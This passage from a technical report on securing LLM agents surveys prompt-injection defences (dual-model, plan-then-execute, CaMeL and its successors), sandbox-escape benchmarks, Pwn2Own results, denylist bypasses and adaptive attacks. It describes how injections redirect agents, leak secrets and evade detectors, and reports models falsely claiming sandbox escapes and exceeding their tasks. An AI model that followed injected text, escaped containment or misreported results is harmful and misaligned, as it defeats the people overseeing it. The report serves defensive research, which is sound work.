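An instruction hidden in the README can spoil the summary, but it cannot reach the model that has the tools. Willison lets the controller pass the quarantined model's answer to that model in one case, when the answer must come from a fixed set of categories and the controller has checked that it is exactly one of them. An inspector with eight labels fits this exception. Free text never qualifies, even after several models have rewritten it, because each model may reproduce the injection in its output.

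Willison calls this solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that lets outside text reach the privileged model defeats it. It also makes the assistant less pleasant to use. The summary might still persuade the user to copy private data into a stranger's website.

*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes a related pattern, plan-then-execute. Many agents choose each step after reading the result of the last one, so any result could redirect them. A plan-then-execute agent writes the whole plan before reading any outside material, and a separate executor carries it out. Injected text cannot add a step, and the executor can be given only the tool that the current step needs. The drawback is that if the instrument package fails with an unexpected error, the plan may contain no suitable next step. The agent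 could write a new plan, but a planner that reads the error message is exposed to injection again.

Fixing an agent's steps in advance does not protect the data that passes between them. Del Rosario and colleagues give the example of an agent that finds a company report online, summarises it and emails the summary to the chief executive. An attacker who controls the website can't change those steps but can put a phishing message into the email.

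The two-model pattern has the same gap. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, retells an example in which a user asks an agent to send a document to Bob, whose address is in some meeting notes. If an attacker has tampered with the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address instead. The agent then follows its plan correctly and sends the document to the wrong person.

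### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), closes this gap by recording where each value came from. It works as follows:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. A special interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.
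3. Where the program has to make sense of outside text, it calls a quarantined model without tools, which must return a particular type of value, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their restrictions.
5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tags and permits or refuses the call. The system can also ask the user.

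In the example with Bob, the address comes from the meeting notes, so it is tagged as untrusted. A policy can block sending the document there unless the address is already on a trusted list or the user approves it.

The guarantee is that the agent makes only tool calls its program provides for, and that each call satisfies the policy. The first part is control-flow integrity, an older idea from software security, and it holds even if every outside text is hostile. The second part depends on how good the policy is, and somebody has to write and maintain that policy.

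The loss of function varies a lot. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL with OpenAI's o3 solved 77 percent of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. In figures reprinted by Zhao and colleagues, CaMeL with Gemini 2.5 Pro completed about half of the banking, office and Slack tasks but only 1.4 percent of the travel tasks, while CaMeL with o4-mini completed 74 percent of the travel tasks. Garby and colleagues found that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved its success rate on the banking tasks.

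Part of the difficulty is that the privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's output before any output exists. Developers can help by documenting the exact format each tool returns.

Several kinds of attack remain possible:

- Injected text can still mislead people. A false summary breaks no rule about tools, and CaMeL does not try to prevent it.
- Injected text can choose between branches that the program already contains. If the program installs a package when the verdict is "safe" and otherwise asks the user, a captured inspector can select the installation.
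- Some tasks require outside text to determine the action, such as adding a meeting to the calendar if an email requests one. CaMeL can ask the user to approve the action, which works badly if it happens often.
- CaMeL trusts the user's own request, so it would not recognise a malicious prompt that somebody had tricked the user into pasting.
- The interpreter tracks values only in its own program. If the program installs the instrument package and runs it, the tags do not follow the data inside the package, so the agent still needs a sandbox.

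CaMeL can also leak secrets through the way it labels variables. Garby and colleagues describe a program in which a public variable, "rich", starts as true and changes to false only if a customer's balance is low. If the balance is high, the variable doesn't change, so the interpreter doesn't mark it as secret. The program can then send an email that reveals the high balance. This is the problem Schneider identified in monitors that observe a single run, because the leak depends on an assignment that only another run would make.

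A second leak comes from the loop that restarts a failed program. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, and the outcome then reveals one bit of it. Because the loop lies outside the tracked program, an attacker can repeat this until the whole secret has leaked.

### Successors from 2026

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents, LLMbda, to close such gaps. Every value carries a label, and every operation passes the labels on. A computer-checked proof establishes a form of noninterference for all programs in the language, including agents that write and run new code. This form allows for the randomness of language models but does not cover what an observer learns from whether a program finishes. A programmer can raise a value's trust level only with an explicit command, so a reviewer can find every place where this happens.

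On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent in this language did about as well as CaMeL without its policy checks, and attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. The proof does not protect against harmful actions that the policy permits.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, check CaMeL's whole program before any tool runs. Their system turns the program into a diagram of possible steps, and a tool called a model checker searches all the paths through it. An operator of the proposed defence could require

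AG(install ⇒ approved),

which means that at every point on every path, the agent installs a package only if the gate has already approved it. If the program breaks the rule, the checker returns an offending path and the privileged model can correct the program. The checker simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs. It can establish that the approval comes first, but not that the approval is deserved.

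CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent and does not automatically extend to a group. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send Julie a summary of some job applicants on Slack. The applicant database contained an injected instruction to send the data to an outside email address. The coordinating agent never showed this text to its own privileged model. But it included the retrieved summary in its request to the agent that sends messages, which treated the request as coming from its user. That agent planned an extra email and sent the data out.

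Peters-Gill and colleagues call this failure "boundary laundering", and it is what Anthropic's warning about sub-agents predicts. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into instructions, which may not depend on the output of any tool, and data, which the receiving agent's privileged model cannot read. If the proposed defence used multi-CaMeL, an inspector's written report would travel only in the data part.

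Five models each attempted 949 attacked tasks. Attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. The attacks came from a fixed set, so the zero success rate is weaker evidence than the argument from the design.

They also measured how much function teams of agents lost on 112 industrial tasks. Applying CaMeL to each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two. Stronger models seem better at planning without seeing the data, so the loss of function from such designs may continue to shrink.

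### The case for defences inside the model

Some tasks do not fit these designs. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers who acknowledge that their patterns deliberately stop agents "from solving arbitrary tasks". An agent trying to get an unfamiliar package to work, for example, must read error messages and decide what to do next. For such tasks, the model has to detect most injections, and the sandbox limits the damage from those the model misses.

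Developers train models to ignore instructions in outside material, and many add classifiers that scan for attacks. Anthropic uses classifiers that look for hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive buttons, and employs people to search for attacks that automated tests miss. These defences let the agent respond to whatever it finds, which a fixed plan does not.

Resistance to prompt injection has improved quickly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security company Gray Swan in which attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 percent of the time on one attempt, 33.6 percent within ten attempts and 63 percent within 100. For the later Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic reports about 0.1 percent on single attempts and 5 to 6 percent after 100 adaptive attempts, also in a Gray Swan test. The tests may differ, but the gap is large. The Decoder's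 *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the success rate over 15 attempts fell from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8 to 2.0 percent for Opus 5.

How often attacks succeed depends on the setting as well as the model. VentureBeat reported that no attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in a coding test, but that 17.8 percent succeeded on the first attempt when the model operated a graphical interface. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6 percent, or 57.1 percent with additional safeguards. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 resisted attacks in direct conversation better than attacks that arrived through tools and outside content. An agent that installs packages gets most of its text through tools, so figures for direct conversation are a poor guide to its safety.

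Browser agents have become more resistant to attack, but the progress is hard to measure. VentureBeat reported that an adaptive attacker succeeded in 31.5 percent of attempts against Opus 4.8 before safeguards were applied, while The Decoder reported no successes against Opus 5 across 129 test scenarios. The Opus 5 result may include protections that the earlier figure leaves out. Even if the 129 scenarios were independent trials, zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3 percent.

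A small rate can still matter for an agent that reads constantly. If each hostile text has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

If each hostile text has a 0.1 percent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.5 percent after 100 texts and 50 percent after 693. Anthropic reports a lower figure of 5 to 6 percent after 100 attempts, even though the attacker could learn from each failure. Attacks therefore probably succeed mainly in certain situations, while the model consistently resists them in most others.

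Most of what an agent reads is harmless. Suppose it reads 1,000 texts a day and one of them is hostile. If each hostile text has a 0.1 percent chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one successful attack in a year is about 31 percent. A company with 1,000 such agents should expect about one success a day. The harm from each success depends on what the agent can reach, which is why Anthropic combines these defences with sandboxes.

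The single-attempt rate also applies only to an attacker who has not rehearsed in private. Narisetty and colleagues cite a study in which adaptive attackers got past most of 12 published defences more than 90 percent of the time, though most of the 12 had reportedly let almost no attacks through before. Those defences are older than Opus 5, so the result does not show that current models would do as badly. But a package author who has found a working injection can use it against every agent that runs on the same model, and the relevant figure for those agents is how often that particular text succeeds.

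## How these defences are tested, and what the tests show

A success rate depends on what the attacker could try and on what the tester counted as success. Most tests cover only one of the three claims behind the proposed defence. Escape tests check whether an agent or a hostile program gets out of a sandbox, so they measure containment. Tests on packages that experts have labelled malicious or harmless measure detection, with the problems of precision and base rates described earlier. The integrity of the verdict has had the least attention. Prompt injection tests usually measure whether an agent takes a harmful action, and few measure whether an inspector sends the gate a false "safe" verdict.

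### Escape tests with known flaws

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* tests containment with SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 tasks from researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. Each task places an agent in a container with a known flaw. Four flaws involve the software that manages groups of containers, eight involve a container's settings or the program that runs it, and six involve the kernel. The container runs inside a virtual machine that serves as the host, and the agent succeeds if it reads a particular file on that machine. The virtual machine still confines an agent that escapes the container.

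The agent can run shell commands and usually has administrator rights inside the container. It knows it has to escape, but not which flaw the task contains. To succeed, it must submit the exact text of the file. This rule matters because some models claimed escapes that had not happened. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 87 percent of the failed attempts that the researchers checked.

Each model made five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and many attempts cost about a dollar. The researchers rated difficulty from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional would need. The largest models usually solved tasks at the two easiest levels, which would take a professional less than half an hour. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each escaped in 40 percent of attempts at difficulty 3, but neither escaped at difficulty 4 or 5.

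About two months after publishing these results, the researchers found that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, could solve every task in the public set at least once in five attempts. They had also raised the limit to 100 million tokens per attempt, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the model. In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures, the sandbox had stopped responding after the model tried a destructive exploit. The researchers count a crash as a failure because it ends the attack and is likely to attract attention.

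A model can score low because it gives up early, not only because it is unable to escape. GPT-5.2 escaped in 27 percent of attempts and the older GPT-5 in 50 percent, but in 92 percent of its failures GPT-5.2 gave up before reaching the token limit. The researchers suspect that changes in training had weakened its skills as an agent, though they could not check this. The score of a model that gives up early is a poor guide to the threat from incoming code, because a malicious package has no such tendency.

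Opus 4.5's success rate on the hard tasks roughly doubled when it was told which flaw the container had. GPT-5, given the same information, improved mainly when its token limit was small. An attacker who knows what software the victim runs may have a similar advantage.

All 18 containers in SandboxEscapeBench were deliberately made vulnerable, so the benchmark measures how well models exploit weak containers. Even a perfect score would not show that a model could escape from a patched and correctly configured one. Testing that would require running the same models in the same containers without the flaws. The benchmark also leaves out zero-days, hypervisor flaws and hardware side channels, and nobody monitored the agents or tried to stop them.

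Some indirect evidence comes from the benchmark's development, during which models found four unintended ways out. These included using default login credentials and exploiting a known kernel flaw in a system prepared for a different task. Routine configuration and patching would have closed both routes.

### Contests for new exploits

The Zero Day Initiative's hacking contest, Pwn2Own, covers some of what SandboxEscapeBench leaves out, because contestants bring new exploits and can target hypervisors. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports that one team won $200,000 for breaking out of a virtual machine on VMware's ESXi hypervisor and running code in another virtual machine on the same host. A second team's ESXi exploit failed. Two of three teams broke out of containers through NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to graphics processors.

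The organisers also offered $100,000 for an escape from Firecracker and $50,000 for an escape from KVM, according to Childs's *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* (2026). Childs's published schedule lists no attempt on either, so the contest does not show that they would have withstood one. The unclaimed prizes are weak evidence that such exploits are hard to find, because a working exploit might be worth more elsewhere, and because the organisers had to be selective about whom they admitted, as Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) mentions.

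Hardened sandboxes have held under attack in a few cases. Firecracker contained the agent in the Trail of Bits test, although the host froze. The cloud company Modal reported that its platform's isolation held after OpenAI's agents had taken over a customer's container. KNOX, with its kernel rules switched on, stopped every forbidden action in 100 prepared test cases. These results are encouraging, but the first two are single cases and the third comes from the system's own developers.

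The Berlin contest also had a category for coding agents. It is relevant to the integrity of the verdict as well as to containment, because an inspector may run on the same software. Childs recorded these results over three days:

| Product | Attempts | Worked with a new flaw | Worked with a known flaw | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Cursor | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Code and Claude Desktop | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

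Ten of the 11 attacks worked and earned a total of $205,000. The organisers pay less for a flaw that somebody has already reported or used, but the known flaws still worked on the contest machines, so anyone running the same versions would have been exposed.

The results show that skilled attackers could compromise all three companies' agents through material that the agents handle in ordinary use. The success rate of ten out of 11 does not represent typical attackers, since people enter such a contest only when they think they have a working exploit. Trend Micro traces the flaws to developer tools with more power than is safe for an agent, and to prompts that ask users to accept risks they may be unable to judge. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Pixel 10 Exploits Earned Hackers $560,000 at Pwn2Own*, reports that coding tools were among the products exploited at the next contest, in Ireland in October.

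The rules gave no prize for only persuading a model to say something, so getting an inspector to call a malicious package safe would probably not have won, even though it could get the package past the gate. The rules also excluded attacks that need the agent's permission prompts switched off, as they were when the Nx malware started its victims' AI tools.

### Testing the rules themselves

A sandbox that works as designed can still fail if its rules are wrong. *SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and McGregor, 2025) is a set of hand-written tests for environments that run untrusted code. The tests check whether code can obtain sensitive information, tamper with files, communicate with the outside or carry out other dangerous operations. Rabin and colleagues ran them on an open-source version of Dyff, a framework for assessing AI models, and report that the tests accurately showed the limits on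 a model instructed to write malicious code.

These tests check only whether the sandbox blocks the operations on the list. They do not search for a way around a restriction, as an agent in SandboxEscapeBench does. But an operator can repeat them after every change of settings, and they can catch simple mistakes. For example, a test that tried to reach an outside server when no domains were allowed would have exposed the bug in Anthropic's sandbox software that GitLab describes.

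Coding agents can check each shell command against a denylist, a list of forbidden commands, before running it. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, tested denylist rules that people had written for their own projects. Different commands can often do the same thing, so a list may block the familiar ones and miss the rest. One project's list blocked six common ways of displaying files that may contain passwords, but missed ordinary commands for copying and comparing files, which can also display them.

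Chen and Lin's program, ShellSieve, searches for such gaps as follows:

1. A language model reads a command's documentation and proposes a way to use it for one of seven file operations, such as reading or deleting a file.
2. ShellSieve runs the command in a sandbox and checks the effect. For reading, it puts a random marker in a file and looks for the marker in the output.
3. If the command fails, the model sees the error and can revise its proposal, up to five times.
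4. ShellSieve compares the commands that worked with the denylist.

The model may overlook a bypass, but it cannot invent one, because every command has to work in the sandbox before ShellSieve reports it.

Chen and Lin applied this to 1,709 denylists from GitHub projects that use Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode. For each of the seven operations, they looked at the lists that blocked at least one command that could perform it. Between 69.0 and 98.6 percent of those lists, depending on the operation, failed to block another command that could do the same thing. The evaluation took three hours and cost $25 in model fees.

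The study infers what each author wanted to forbid from what the list blocks, so some of these gaps may be deliberate, though an attacker can still use them. An author might leave out a command because the agent needs it for harmless work. Commands that can perform several of the seven operations got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for commands that can perform only one.

Blocking all the file-reading methods ShellSieve found would require adding an average of 217 commands to each denylist. A kernel rule on the file itself, which Landlock can enforce, does not need this list because each of those commands has to open the file through the kernel. Chen and Lin's results are therefore strong evidence against relying on command denylists, but not against sandboxes that control access to the files.

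### Fixed and adaptive injection attacks

AgentDojo gives an agent simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks, and plants instructions in the material the agent's tools return. Testers count how often the agent follows the planted instructions and how often it completes the user's task. The standard attacks are fixed and public, so researchers can easily compare defences and repeat each other's tests. However, developers can also tune a defence to these attacks, and real attackers can write new ones.

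*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to make a model break its rules. Its automated attackers repeatedly proposed texts, scored the model's responses and revised the most promising ones. In one version, a language model suggested the revisions. In another, the attacking model also learned from its scores through reinforcement learning. More than 500 people also tried to beat the defences in an online competition.

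On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, Nasr and colleagues measured success rates as low as 1 percent against two of the defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. The developers of a third, MetaSecAlign, had reported 2 percent. Adaptive attacks did far better:

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off text so that the model can tell the user's request from outside material | Over 95% |
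| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside material | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Use a separate model to detect attacks | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to detect attacks | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a different request and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

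Many of the successful texts did not look malicious. Some presented the harmful action as a routine step the agent had to complete before doing what the user wanted. A detector that flagged all such texts would also flag many legitimate instructions. Combining several detectors did not solve the problem, though Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

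The automated search succeeded in 69 percent of a selected set of scenarios, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. A defence that withstands an automated attack may therefore still fail against human attackers.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous conditions, including large computing budgets and, when attacking detectors, feedback on how suspicious each text looked. They also used different benchmarks for different defences, so the table is not a ranking. The defences date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models resist adaptive attacks much better, as Claude Opus 4.7's attack success rate of 5 to 6 percent after 100 attempts suggests.

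However, 100 attempts is a small number. One standard automated attack that Nasr and colleagues discuss makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total. A package author who can query a copy of the victim's model could make far more than 100 attempts, so the results for newer models probably understate what a patient attacker could achieve.

An adaptive test of CaMeL or one of its successors should focus on the kinds of attack that the system's guarantee does not cover. The code review experiment described earlier is the closest thing to an adaptive test of inspectors.

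### What a clean result proves

Suppose that testers make 300 attacks on a defence and all of them fail. The true success rate could still be above zero. If each attack succeeds with probability p, and the attacks are independent, the chance that all n fail is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p for which this chance is 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> ≈ 3/n.

If all 300 attacks in a test fail, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the attack success rate is about 1 percent. At any higher rate, at least one attack would succeed in more than 95 percent of such tests.

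| Attacks without a success | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row applies to a single SandboxEscapeBench task. A model that fails all five attempts at the task might still succeed almost half the time. Even a bound of 1 percent is modest protection against an attacker who can keep trying. Testers would need about three million attacks without a success to bring the bound down to one in a million.

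The attacks also have to be independent. Suppose the 300 attacks consist of 30 different texts, each used ten times. If a text that fails once always fails, the repetitions add no information, and the correct bound is 9.5 percent instead of 1 percent.

Most importantly, the bound covers only attacks like those in the test. Prompt Sandwiching let through very few of AgentDojo's fixed attacks. Testing it on thousands more of the same kind would have estimated that low rate precisely, but adaptive attacks succeeded over 95 percent of the time. Nasr and colleagues conclude that an experiment cannot prove a defence robust and can at most show that determined attempts to break it failed.

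A formal proof covers attacks that nobody has thought of. The seL4 proofs, for example, apply to every program that might run on the kernel, as long as their assumptions hold. Testing the real machine with its actual settings can reveal that one of those assumptions is false, so where a proof exists, testers can concentrate on checking its assumptions.

### The lack of shared tests

Rashidi's review of 39 papers found that defences are hardly ever tested against the same attacks, which is the comparison an operator would want when choosing between them. Five of the papers propose ways to isolate an agent, and six propose finer control over which actions it may take. None of the 11 compares its system with one of the other kind on a shared benchmark.

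One sandbox in the review, which can undo an agent's actions, intercepted every high-risk command in its own evaluation. The Open Agent Passport, which checks each tool call before it runs, reduced attackers' success rate from 74.6 percent to zero under a strict policy. Because the two systems were tested against different attacks, these results do not show which is better, or whether an operator who has one would gain anything by adding the other.

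Rashidi suggests running both kinds of system on SandboxEscapeBench or on RedCode, a collection of more than 4,000 tests with risky code. Duddu and colleagues took a step in this direction in the KNOX experiment by running the same 100 cases with and without kernel rules. The rules helped by stopping forbidden actions inside running tools, which a comparison that used only tool calls would have missed.

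The review also found that all the systems assume a correct policy. ShellSieve's results make this doubtful, since most of the denylists did not fully block what they were apparently meant to. Rashidi recommends testing the newer access control systems against the bypasses that ShellSieve found. It would also be worth having ordinary developers write the policies for such a test, because a system's designers are likely to configure it better than its users will.

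The wording of the task can also change a test's result. Rashidi describes a study of 500 scenarios that measured how often agents did things nobody had asked for, with no attacker involved. Claude Code never exceeded its task when the prompt stated what it was authorised to do, but it exceeded its task in 17.1 percent of runs when the researchers removed that statement. Testers who write unusually careful prompts may therefore find less harm than users will experience.

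Rashidi's search was not exhaustive, so the review may have missed papers that contain comparisons. Its finding still fits the rest of the evidence, in which developers mostly test their own systems on attacks they chose themselves.

### Testing the whole pipeline

A test of the whole proposed defence could run ordinary tasks, such as summarising the instrument file, under four arrangements: no defence, the sandbox alone, the inspector and gate alone, and all the parts together. Comparing the results would show what each part contributes. The test would need a second boundary around it, like SandboxEscapeBench's virtual machine, because a test of hacking skills can extend onto the internet, as happened with OpenAI's agents.

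The main measure would be the harm that adaptive attacks cause. Testers could put marked credentials and readings in the agent's environment and count how often a marker reaches an outside server. They could also count how often a payload runs outside the sandbox or falsifies the summary. The attackers should know the design, have a private copy to practise on, and include people as well as software. Because results depend heavily on effort, testers should report them at several levels of effort, as SandboxEscapeBench does for different numbers of tokens.

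Measuring how often the inspector and the sandbox both fail requires sending the same packages through both. Testing them separately is not enough, because their failures may not be independent. The packages that pass the inspector may come mainly from the most skilled attackers, whose payloads are also the most likely to defeat the sandbox.

Testers would also have to measure how much useful code the defence blocks, using harmless packages in realistic proportions, including obscure ones. The number of tasks the agent fails to finish matters more than the number of blocked packages, because the agent can sometimes use another package. In tests, Agent-Sentry, a monitor that Rashidi describes, stopped 94.3 percent of the injections that would otherwise have succeeded. It allowed 95.1 percent of harmless runs, so an operator could expect it to interrupt about five in every 100.

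Testers should measure time to detection from when a payload first acts until somebody stops it, because an alert doesn't always lead anyone to intervene. In June, OpenAI's staff investigated an alert and let the test continue. Testers could compare this time with how long the agent's credentials remain valid. If a credential expires after an hour and the response takes a day, an attacker can use the credential before anyone intervenes.

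The burden on the operator includes computing, delays and the number of decisions the user has to make. Tests should also report the resources an attacker needs. An attacker can reuse the result of one successful search against every victim with the same defence, while each operator has to inspect every new package.
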